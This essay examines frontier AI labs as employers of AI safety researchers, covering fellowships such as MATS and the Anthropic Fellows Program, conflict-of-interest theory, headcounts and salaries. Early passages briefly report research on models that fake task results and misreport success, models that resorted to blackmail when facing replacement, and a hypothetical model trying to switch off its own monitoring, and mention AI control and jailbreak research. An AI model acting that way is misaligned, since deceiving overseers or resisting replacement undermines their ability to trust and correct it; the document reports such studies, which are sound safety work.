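# Frontier AI labs as the main employers of AI safety researchers, and what this means for researchers' independence

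## AI safety research, the labs and the training programmes

AI safety research examines how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Safety researchers work mainly on these questions, through experiments on AI models or research on laws and institutions. Some work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Others work for charities, government bodies and universities, where their job often includes judging what the labs are doing. Researchers in both groups often entered the field through a fellowship, a paid training programme of some months in which newcomers do a research project under an established mentor.

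### What safety researchers do

Technical work mostly means experiments on models. To test whether a model will deceive its user, for example, a researcher can give it a programming task that can't be solved honestly, leave it a way to fake the result, and then compare its report with the log of what it did. If the model reports success but the log shows failure, the report could be a lie or a mistake, so the researcher repeats the test with changes, such as a warning against faking or a hint that nobody will check. If the model makes false reports more often when it is less likely to be caught, a mistake becomes an unlikely explanation.

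Fellows at Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, ran a similar but larger test. They placed 16 models in simulated companies, where each could read sensitive information and send emails on its own. Anthropic reports that models from different labs behaved harmfully, including by resorting to blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals.

Other technical researchers don't stage scenarios like that. Interpretability researchers look at the numbers passing between a model's artificial neurons to find out how it reached an answer. AI control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and study what monitoring and limits would keep it harmless anyway, and a few other researchers prove theorems.

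Policy work results in a document, such as a draft rule for a government that wants labs to report serious incidents, much as airlines report near-misses. Most of the difficulty is in the definitions. The drafter has to decide whether it counts as an incident if a model helps a criminal into a hospital's network but the hospital notices in time, or if a model that nobody outside the lab ever uses tries to switch off its own monitoring during an internal test. The drafter also has to settle how many days a lab gets to report, which agency receives the report and how much of it the public may read. A shorter deadline brings the warning sooner but with fewer facts. A researcher on this problem would read the reporting rules of other industries, talk to people in the labs and in government, and publish a draft that explains its reasons.

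### Who employs them

The best-known frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini). Their safety staff test models before release, design safeguards and publish papers. The research can go straight into a product. For example, an Anthropic fellow developed a fast way to block new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and Anthropic calls that work a key component of its safeguards.

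Nonprofit research groups also work on AI safety outside the labs. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, is known for its work on AI control. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group in the same city, looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organisations in the field. Policy researchers work at institutions such as GovAI and the think tank RAND.

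Independent evaluators test the labs' models and publish what they find. METR, a nonprofit, measures how capable models are and whether they could do dangerous things without human help, and Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming. Governments have also set up testing bodies, and the most prominent is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Universities employ safety researchers in groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Mila in Montreal. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the front page of MATS, the largest fellowship, lists employers of all these kinds among those that have hired its former fellows.

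Unlike the other organisations, the labs own the models. Outside researchers can use freely downloadable models and whatever the labs sell to any paying customer, but they need a lab's permission, known as model access, for anything more.

### MATS, from application to job

MATS is an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London. It began in late 2021 as a six-week trial that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran under the name ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The trial's only mentor was Evan Hubinger, who then worked at MIRI. He chose a set of earlier research posts, and each participant ended the trial by explaining and extending one of them.

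MATS grew quickly on philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three grants totalling $1,008,127 for the second cohort alone. The *Summer 2022* cohort, the first at full scale, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The *Summer 2026* cohort was for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the mentors' organisations included Anthropic, UK AISI, Redwood Research, ARC and LawZero. In autumn 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three and added tracks for biosecurity and for people founding new organisations, bringing the total to seven. Since the 2021 trial, 631 researchers have taken part. Hubinger now leads a team at Anthropic.

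MATS requires no previous experience in AI safety, but applicants in practice need some tangible research output, according to the host's programme notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-founder Ryan Kidd. Many applicants therefore first take a course or attend a bootcamp such as ARENA in London, which teaches engineers the necessary skills in four to five weeks.

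For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS asked applicants to describe their background, write some short answers, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two referees. Technical applicants who passed this stage then took a test of research taste, a coding test of three to five hours, or both. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory, cites an estimate that the selective full-time fellowships accept 3 to 10% of applicants.

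Applicants next choose a mentor, which also largely settles their subject. MATS divides each track into streams, each run by one mentor or a few who share a research agenda. Applicants rank the streams they want. Mentors read the applications, often interview applicants or set them a trial task, and then rank them. A matching process uses both rankings to decide the offers. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants have a lot to read. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, an applicant's account from December 2026, Garg describes going through mentors' pages project by project and treats each project as a clue to what senior researchers think is worth pursuing.

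Fellows' say over their projects varies a good deal between streams. In the summer 2026 cohort, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream assigned the direction and let fellows choose the tactics. A mentor in the theory of agents discussed the options with fellows and aimed to settle on a topic by the second week. The largest, which MATS calls the megastream, opens with a pitch session run by Anthropic. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations present projects they would like to see done. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say on its milestones.

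Fellows work on the project full-time for 10 to 12 weeks. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager on the MATS staff helps when the work stalls. They submit a research plan about halfway through and present a poster at a symposium at the end. The paper usually takes longer. MATS (2026) offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. About three-quarters of fellows continue, so on average the extension makes up about 60% of a fellow's time in MATS.

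By then the mentor has watched the fellow work for months and is the obvious person to write a reference. MATS's research managers also give career advice and help with job applications. Nina Panickssery, for example, joined MATS in summer 2023 with Hubinger, who was by then at Anthropic, as her mentor. The project became a paper on steering the behaviour of Meta's Llama 2 model, which won an award at a leading conference. Anthropic hired her as a research scientist, and she has since mentored MATS fellows herself. Not all of Hubinger's fellows join Anthropic, and one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, went on to run Apollo Research.

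Researchers who want more time before taking a permanent post can now also do a MATS residency, which supports them for 6 to 24 months on their own research agendas. According to cleverhack, it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually.

Most other fellowships resemble MATS on a smaller scale. At LASR Labs in London, small teams complete a technical project in 13 weeks. ERA in Cambridge lasts ten weeks and also covers governance, while Astra in Berkeley lasts five months. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a programme that ran from January to April, in which each fellow carried out a supervised governance project.

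### When the lab runs the programme

MATS draws its mentors from many organisations, while in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic chooses the fellows, supplies the mentors and pays the stipends. Anthropic introduced the programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with a first cohort in March 2025. Fellows would spend six months on safety research with Anthropic's researchers without being employees, and the aim was for each to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

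The pilot became a standing programme. More than 200 people have now taken part, several cohorts start each year, and the term has been shortened to four months. Anthropic describes the work as research on some of its own highest-priority safety questions. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Fellows do not need a PhD or previous machine learning experience. A 2026 estimate puts the acceptance rate at about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, compared with 3 to 10% at other selective fellowships.

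The subject matter has also widened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers notice for engineering students, lists five tracks for the January 2027 cohort. Two are AI safety and AI security. The other three are machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired behaviour), and economics and policy.

OpenAI followed in April 2026 with its own pilot programme, the Safety Fellowship. OpenAI (2026) describes it as support for independent safety research by outsiders, with mentoring from OpenAI staff and desks in a shared Berkeley office. The table compares the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes with MATS, using the terms each organisation advertised for its current or next cohort.

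| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2027 | Four months from January 2027 | September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Mentors | Labs, nonprofits and others | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
| Pay | $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals | $4,615 a week (economics and policy track) | Monthly stipend |
| Computing budget | Up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month, depending on track | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support |
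| References | Two names with the application | Possible later in the process | Required |

A lab's fellowship does not necessarily give researchers access to its internal models. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with downloadable models and publicly available paid services, and OpenAI's fellows get no access to internal systems. Anthropic also has newer schemes for experienced people. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post is open to philosophers, economists, lawyers and other scholars, who use internal testing tools to evaluate and improve Claude's reasoning in their own subject. The post lasts four months and pays $100,000 to $167,000. In November 2026 Anthropic also took applications for a residency of six weeks to six months, aimed at professors, company founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI. It pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and Anthropic wants every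 resident to be able to continue doing AI research full-time afterwards, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

Does the prospect of a job at a frontier lab change which risks safety researchers study and which criticisms of the labs they make in public? If so, how much weight should a reader give to what these researchers say and what they leave unsaid?

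## What independence means, and the argument that it is at risk

A safety researcher is independent if they can reach and publish a conclusion a lab would dislike without expecting a serious personal loss. A researcher who has never criticised a lab may still be independent, since they may have found nothing to criticise. But researchers who believe that a lab rejects applicants who have criticised it are less independent, even if the lab has never done so.

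A researcher can fail to reach a conclusion, or can reach it and fail to publish it. Researchers who see a problem and keep quiet know that something is holding them back, but those who have gradually stopped seeing the problem after years of working beside a lab's staff are unaware of any constraint and will sincerely say they feel free.

Labs have less reason to dislike bad news about their models than criticism of their own conduct, such as a claim that they released a model too early or should not be building the next one. Anthropic itself published its fellows' experiment in which models resorted to blackmail, and a result like that can even help a lab by strengthening the case for more safety research. A researcher may therefore be quite free to criticise models but much less free to criticise the company that makes them.

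### What researchers depend on

A researcher who displeases a lab can put at risk their current job, their funding, their access to models, their chances of a future job, or their relationships with friends and colleagues.

Researchers' current employers have the most direct influence on them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee on the company's review process, in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. The former employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said the process affected which projects people took on, because they saw little point in spending time on a paper that the reviewers might not approve.

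Researchers outside the labs depend on their funders, who can include lab staff. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, but a donor without that control can still decide not to give again. Sometimes the lab pays directly. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

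Many of the field's other donors give because they fear what advanced AI could do, and depending on them could push researchers towards harsher criticism. But these donors can also have ties to the labs. The best known of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which according to Transformer has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

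Model access matters for independence even when a lab doesn't pay the evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR lists 15 public reports on particular models, 12 of which it wrote in partnership with the developer. The other three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

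Pressure from friends and colleagues is harder to document. A researcher who harshly criticizes a lab in public can lose friends even if their career is unaffected. According to Transformer, almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. Many in the field also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to the movement.

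Unlike the other four, a possible future employer leaves no record. A researcher can disclose a grant, a shareholding or an access agreement much more easily than a vague intention to apply to Anthropic in two years, which they may not have admitted to themselves.

The five should be kept apart because silence looks the same whichever of them causes it. In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus writes that many people in AI safety consciously criticise the labs less in public to stay on good terms with them, and that many of them have said so to Brangus directly. Brangus says they want good terms for access to models and the possibility of working with a lab later. A law that guaranteed access would free these people to speak if access is the real reason, but it would change little if they are hoping for a job.

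### Conflict of interest

The standard account of the problem comes from medicine, where researchers often have ties to the companies whose products they study. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is what the profession exists to serve, such as patients' welfare or valid research. The secondary interest is something else the professional wants, such as money.

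The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which a committee of the Institute of Medicine wrote in 2009, builds on Thompson's work. The committee describes a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, and adds that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone. Saying that a researcher has a conflict therefore describes their situation and implies nothing about their honesty. Most secondary interests, such as wanting a good job, are also legitimate.

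People who are told they have a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let it affect them, or that others should judge their work, not their circumstances. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely determine a person's motives, and that trying would be very intrusive. A conflict can also influence people without their noticing. Most people affected by the work lack the expertise to judge it, and experts may be able to judge it only after the harm is done. Many professional decisions are also close calls, with reasonable arguments on either side. In AI safety, whether a lab's safeguards are good enough for its next model is usually a close call, and no experiment settles it in advance.

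Rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern money. The committee explains that money is no more corrupting than other interests but is easier to measure, and that drug companies can't hand out professional rewards such as scientific prizes. Frontier labs can come much closer, because besides high pay they offer interesting problems, well-known co-authors and models that nobody else has. A rule that covered only money would therefore miss much of what attracts researchers to them.

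The committee lists professional advancement among the secondary interests, but almost every researcher wants to advance, so this interest does little to distinguish one researcher from another. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the term had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson and the Institute of Medicine began explaining it. For AI safety, the useful cases are those in which the organisation that could give the reward is also the one being judged. A safety researcher who hopes to join OpenAI may well be writing about OpenAI, whereas a young historian who wants a professorship seldom writes about the university that might offer it.

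### Dependence corruption

A person or an organisation can have a conflict of interest in making a particular judgement. *Institutional Corruptions*, by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2013), describes what happens when a whole system comes to depend on the wrong people. Lessig imagines Lesterland, a country much like the United States except that it holds two elections. Only people named Lester, about 0.05% of the population, can vote in the first. Everyone can vote in the second, but only candidates who did very well among the Lesters can stand.

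Candidates in Lesterland have a reason to please the Lesters, though not so openly that they put off other voters. They have an equally strong reason to keep the Lesters' special election. Lessig thinks American campaign finance works like this, with large donors as the Lesters, and he calls the result dependence corruption. An institution is corrupt in this sense when it has come to depend on something other than what it was meant to depend on. Lessig sees independence as the right kind of dependence, as when an independent court depends on the law. He counts even innocent behaviour as part of the corruption, so no politician has to take a bribe or behave badly for it to exist. He still holds people responsible for failing to change the system.

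Lessig has since applied the idea to finance, the media and academia, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. In AI safety, the labs would be the Lesters. The two incentives suggest that researchers would criticise the labs enough to stay credible, for instance over a badly designed test, but would say less about whether the labs should be building frontier models or employing so many of the people who assess the danger.

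The comparison holds only if a lab's approval is close to necessary for a good career in the field, and if what labs reward conflicts with what the public needs from researchers. If labs hire whoever does the most rigorous work, including their critics, researchers' dependence on labs does much less harm.

Even then, Lessig's idea fits AI safety imperfectly. He can easily identify the corruption of Congress because one of the Federalist Papers supports his claim that Congress should depend on the people alone. AI safety has no such text, and people in the field disagree about whom its researchers should answer to. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, argues that Lessig's idea is little help where influence doesn't come from dependence. Politicians may need nothing from the lobbyists they travel with, yet still give them more of a hearing than other citizens. Friendships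 between safety researchers and lab staff can work in the same way. Thompson also discusses critics who reject the idea of corruption without a culprit, including Ferretti, who holds that it can always be traced to individuals who are to blame.

### Five hard cases

A MATS fellow whose mentor works at Anthropic is neither employed nor funded by the lab, since donors pay the stipend. But the mentor's endorsement counts towards extending the fellowship, the mentor will probably write a reference for the fellow, and the fellow may want to join the mentor's team. The fellow can safely report that Claude cheats on some task, because the mentor hopes to learn about such behavior. Writing an essay arguing that Anthropic broke a promise would feel much riskier. The fellow has a conflict of interest when writing about the company, and whether they are also less than fully independent depends on how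 they think the mentor would react.

Some evaluators need a lab's permission to test, and the lab decides how much access they get. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

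A METR employee who writes a harsh report keeps their salary, because METR pays it. METR itself has more to lose, since a lab could refuse it access to the next model. The test of independence therefore has to cover METR as well as its staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also tells staff to comment on labs using only public information, and to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications, so confidentiality alone may explain why an evaluator says nothing about a lab.

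A tenured professor with a standing offer from a lab has an excellent outside option, meaning the best job they could get if no lab would hire them, because they already have tenure. They can criticise the lab without losing anything that matters to them if they don't care about the offer, but they could lose a great deal if they have been planning to accept it next year. Nobody else can tell which is true. The offer creates a conflict of interest either way, but the professor is independent only if they don't care about it.

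A former employee who still holds shares needs no further favours from the lab. One critical article is also unlikely to move the value of a very large company, so publishing it costs them little money, provided the lab can't cancel the shares or block their sale. The greater risk is that the shares bias their judgement, because someone whose savings are tied up in Anthropic has an ongoing reason to find its plans sensible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts this concern for evaluators, saying they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Such shares don't fit neatly under any of the five kinds of dependence, but they are closest to funding, even though the money comes from a past employer.

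The last case is a researcher who would never take a lab job but whose students would. The Institute of Medicine's committee counts favours to students and colleagues as a secondary interest, so this researcher has a conflict of interest. On a strict reading the researcher is still independent, because any loss would fall on somebody else. But most supervisors care what happens to their students, and a professor whose students can't get the jobs they want will find it harder to recruit new ones. A professor who expects this to happen has something to lose personally.

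### The argument in five premises

The worry is that lab jobs reduce what the public hears from people well placed to judge the labs. This argument depends on several steps, any of which could turn out to be false.

1. Labs offer most of the jobs that safety researchers want. A simple count of posts can't settle this, because it matters which jobs researchers prefer. The premise would be false if nonprofits, universities and governments together offered more of the attractive posts, or if people with offers from both sides usually turned the labs down.

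2. Many safety researchers hope for one of these jobs. A lab doesn't have to be their first choice, since a fallback is also worth protecting. A confidential survey in which few researchers outside the labs said they would accept a lab job would refute the premise.

3. They believe that public criticism would hurt their chances. This concerns researchers' beliefs, so a lab could hire its critics quite happily and the premise could still be true, if word hadn't got around. It would be false if researchers said in confidence that they expected criticism to make no difference, or to help by getting them noticed.

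4. So some of them withhold or soften criticism, or choose topics that labs like. Economists' models of career incentives explain how the hope of a job could have this effect. The evidence against it would be that researchers who want lab jobs criticise labs as often and as sharply as similar researchers who don't, and study the same things. "Some" is a low bar, and a handful of cases would clear it. What matters in practice is how many people hold back, and whether they are the ones who know most.

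5. So public expert opinion is more favourable to labs than private opinion. If safety researchers gave the same views in anonymous surveys as they do under their own names, this would be false, however many of them had worried about their careers. It would also be false if the gap ran the other way, perhaps because researchers exaggerate their criticism to please worried donors. How far readers should correct for a gap depends on its size.

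The fifth premise follows only from the part of the fourth that concerns criticism. Labs' influence on which topics get studied could cause harm without making researchers' public opinions differ from their private ones. If hardly anyone studies a question because labs have no interest in it, researchers will have no private view of it to hide, and they will appear candid in a survey.

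## How far the labs dominate the job market for safety researchers

The argument that researchers' independence is at risk starts from the premises that labs offer most of the jobs safety researchers want and that many researchers hope to get one. People who call the labs the field's main employer may mean that labs have most of the jobs, most of the highly skilled people, most of the new hires, or most of the jobs researchers would choose first. Labs can be far ahead of other employers on one of these measures and behind on another.

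In a hypothetical field of twelve researchers and twelve jobs, one lab has four of the jobs and four nonprofits have two each. The lab is the first choice of nine of the researchers. It hires first and takes three of the four best people, plus a promising beginner. The lab then has a third of the jobs, but it employs three-quarters of the top researchers and is the first choice of three-quarters of the field. If it is also growing faster than the nonprofits, it may make most of next year's hires.

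If one lab employs four of a field's twelve safety researchers and five of the other eight want to join it, those five may have a reason to hold back criticism of the lab. A headcount would miss this because it counts all eight simply as working elsewhere. If the lab instead employed eight of the twelve and none of the other four wanted to join, it would dominate the headcount without giving those four a reason to hold back.

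### Who employs the most people

The most detailed headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on AI safety. The totals were about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The table shows the labs and some of the other large employers.

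| Employer | Technical | Policy, governance and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| UK AISI | 50 | 25 |
| METR | 31 | not listed |
| GovAI | not listed | 40 |
| European AI Office | not listed | 50 |
| All organisations | 620 | 489 |

On these figures, the four labs have about 15% of the technical posts and 4% of the policy posts, and the largest single employer of technical safety researchers is a government body.

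The figures are rough, probably too low in some places and too high in others. A university researcher who does technical safety work objected that the compiler had counted people at safety organisations rather than people working on safety, which missed many academics and others who don't use the label. The compiler agreed that this was a problem. Chinese research institutes are also thinly covered. In the other direction, a researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 policy staff said that perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks of very advanced AI. The nonprofit Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

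The figure of 40 for Anthropic looks especially low. The compiler classed all 40 under interpretability, but Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a separate team that covers seven other areas, from AI control to the possible welfare of models. The table also has a low figure for at least one employer outside the labs, UK AISI, which puts its own technical staff at more than 100, twice the number listed.

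If the compiler missed two out of every three safety researchers at the labs and nobody anywhere else, the labs would have had 270 of the field's 800 technical staff, or about a third. Growth since September 2025 could also have raised the labs' share. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling. If all the labs' safety teams tripled in a year and everyone else grew by 21%, the field's average rate in the headcount, the labs would have about 30% of technical jobs by now.

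The labs' share of technical jobs passes 50% only if both suppositions are true. That seems unlikely, because the first assumes that the compiler missed nobody outside the labs, and UK AISI's figure shows that some people were missed. A share between 15% and 35% fits the evidence better. The labs' share of policy jobs is much smaller. Even if the compiler left out 20 policy researchers at Anthropic, the labs would have only 8% of the total.

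### Who employs the best people

In an April 2026 essay on whether the AI safety community had already lost, the writer thought that Anthropic now clearly employed the majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill. In 2024, the essay says, Anthropic probably had the largest share but still less than half. The essay, which was written very quickly, gives no figures for these claims and doesn't explain how to measure skill.

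If Anthropic had 40 of the 620 technical researchers in the headcount, each would have to count for more than 14 people elsewhere, on average, for Anthropic to have the majority. If it had 150 and the other figures were right, each would have to count for about four. Research ability is uneven enough that four isn't absurd, especially at a company that pays very well and turns away nearly everyone who applies to its fellowship. Fourteen is hard to believe, since many nonprofits are also very selective and the other labs have strong safety researchers too.

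Most of the disagreement in the replies was over a stronger claim in the same essay, that the AI safety community has no real independent existence outside Anthropic. One reader called this an exaggeration, since there are plenty of other organisations, and suggested that the real complaint might be that too many of them are friendly to Anthropic. Another took the writer to mean that only Anthropic and its close partners still have much influence on events, and thought this was false for policy, forecasting and public opinion but fairly plausible for technical work.

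The replies also included reasons why technical talent might collect in the labs. Many of the behaviours most worth studying don't appear in small models. Labs also publish some results late or not at all, so an outsider who finds something interesting can't be sure that a lab didn't find it first. A very good researcher who doesn't care about salary could reasonably prefer a lab for these reasons.

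The majority claim remains a guess by one well-placed observer, but even a weaker version would matter. If labs employ a fifth of technical researchers and half of the best ones, the people most able to spot a serious mistake by a lab are much more likely than the average researcher to work at a lab.

### Where fellows go

Hiring figures are a better measure of the labs' pull than headcounts, because newcomers base their expectations on where people like them have recently found work.

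The clearest figure is Anthropic's report that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts of its own programme went on to work full-time on safety at the company. Anthropic says it has also helped many more to do so at other organisations. If 150 of the programme's 200 or more participants have finished, Anthropic has hired more than 50 people this way, more than the whole technical safety staff that the 2025 headcount gave it. The share was higher in the first cohort, at over 40%, but Anthropic had planned for only 10 to 15 fellows, so this was a handful of people.

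The premise that many researchers hope for a lab job almost certainly holds for these fellows. At least 35% accepted one, and some of the others presumably applied and were turned down. But people who apply to a fellowship at Anthropic are likely to think well of the company already, so the figure can't be generalized to the whole field.

MATS fellows go to a wider range of employers, and their destinations are harder to establish. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, was working on capabilities (making models more powerful), as were two others who answered late. According to MATS, two of these three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text.

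The survey can't show how many alumni work for labs, because people on the labs' safety teams generally put themselves in the same category as people at nonprofits. A reader asked MATS for the number at labs in any role, and MATS replied that it was researching where each former fellow had ended up and would publish the results separately. The survey shows that in early to mid-2024 a large minority of alumni had no employer in the ordinary sense. Some were happy with this, but one had found living on short-term grants too stressful and had been applying for safety jobs for years.

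A newer survey, MATS (2026), does not give a reliable figure for the share of alumni at frontier labs. It analysed answers from alumni who chose to respond in the third quarter of 2025. In the latest cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Across the nine cohorts, the share at labs ranges from 50% to 100%. These categories clearly overlap, and the lab figures are far too high given how many alumni are known to work at nonprofits, universities and government bodies. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. The survey is more useful on what helped people afterwards, with 30 respondents naming a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor.

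MATS reports that, overall, about 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, and 10% founded an AI safety organisation. This is consistent with the 2024 survey, but it again combines lab safety teams with nonprofits.

The largest dataset across programmes also lacks a complete figure for employment at labs. In 2025 a researcher reviewed the public profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. About 80% seemed to work in AI safety, and about 4.5%, or some 30 people, worked at frontier labs, not counting those on the labs' safety teams. The review was quick and partly done with AI tools, and the researcher decided case by case whether a job counted as AI safety. A third of the profiles came from MATS and many of the rest from policy programmes, so even a complete figure for labs would depend heavily on which fellowships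 were included.

These figures rule out the worry that most fellowships mainly supply people to build more powerful models, but they don't show how many fellows join the labs as safety researchers. The only firm number for that is Anthropic's 35%, which comes from the programme where the share is likely to be highest.

Many fellows will not find a job in the field. One estimate from spring 2026 is that AI safety fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year, about twice as many people as the entire field employed in September 2025. The field has grown since then, and many fellows return to a degree or take a second fellowship, but a typical fellow still faces strong competition for every kind of job. This makes it riskier to offend any large employer, even one that offers only a minority of the jobs.

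### Where fellows would like to go

There is little direct evidence of where fellows want to work. Before a careers fair for its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS asked fellows which organisations interested them, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the top three. This fits the premise that labs offer the jobs researchers want most, but MATS was asking in order to decide whom to invite, and a fellow may want to hear from a company without wanting to work there.

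MATS attributed the result largely to the fellows' subjects. In that cohort, 44% worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, and many of the leading teams on these subjects were at labs. Only 18% worked on testing and demonstrating dangerous abilities, where METR and the government institutes were strong. MATS said fellows generally liked the idea of working at such places but preferred to continue the research they had started. It also acknowledged that labs probably offered better pay and conditions than similarly useful policy jobs.

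A critic who worked in AI policy replied that the reverse was also possible, with people choosing interpretability because they wanted to work at a lab. The critic added that MATS chose the mentors and so had a lot of influence over its fellows' interests. A researcher at Google DeepMind, who admitted to being biased, defended the fellows' preferences, saying that the labs' alignment teams were good places to learn and that there were few other places to do interpretability apart from Apollo Research and some university groups.

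Much of this has changed. By September 2025, the headcount listed nine interpretability groups outside the labs, with about 80 people in total, twice as many as it listed at Anthropic. Six of the nine were founded in 2024, and the largest, the start-up Goodfire, had 29 staff. The mix of subjects at MATS has also changed. By January 2026, evaluations made up 27% of the programme and interpretability 26%, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution. If fellows mostly choose employers by research subject, as MATS believed, a survey today should find more interest in METR, UK AISI and the new companies than in 2024.

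The 2024 MATS alumni survey also shows that many respondents had career plans outside the labs. Many were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work, while others mentioned starting organisations, making grants or continuing independently. One respondent, however, was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, and hoped to gain savings and experience there as well as do useful research.

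A large minority of technical fellows probably hope for a lab job. The share could be a slight majority, but no survey has asked a representative group of researchers whether they would accept a lab job.

### Pay and shares

The table compares salaries for fairly similar work, as given in recent job advertisements. These include the Alignment Science advertisement mentioned above, OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026), and others from the same employers.

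| Employer | Post | Annual salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, San Francisco | Agent safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, San Francisco | Alignment researcher | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| METR, Berkeley | Evaluation researcher or engineer | $286,000–$503,000 | No |
| METR, Berkeley | Infrastructure engineer | $286,000–$429,000 | No |
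| Anthropic, London | Alignment researcher | £250,000–£270,000 | Yes |
| UK AISI, London | Most posts | £65,000–£145,000 | No |

Although METR is a nonprofit, its top advertised salary is about the same as the labs', and its lowest is only slightly below OpenAI's. METR (2026) describes its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs, not counting shares. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* adds that METR might pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated range. A researcher who chooses METR over Anthropic may therefore give up no salary.

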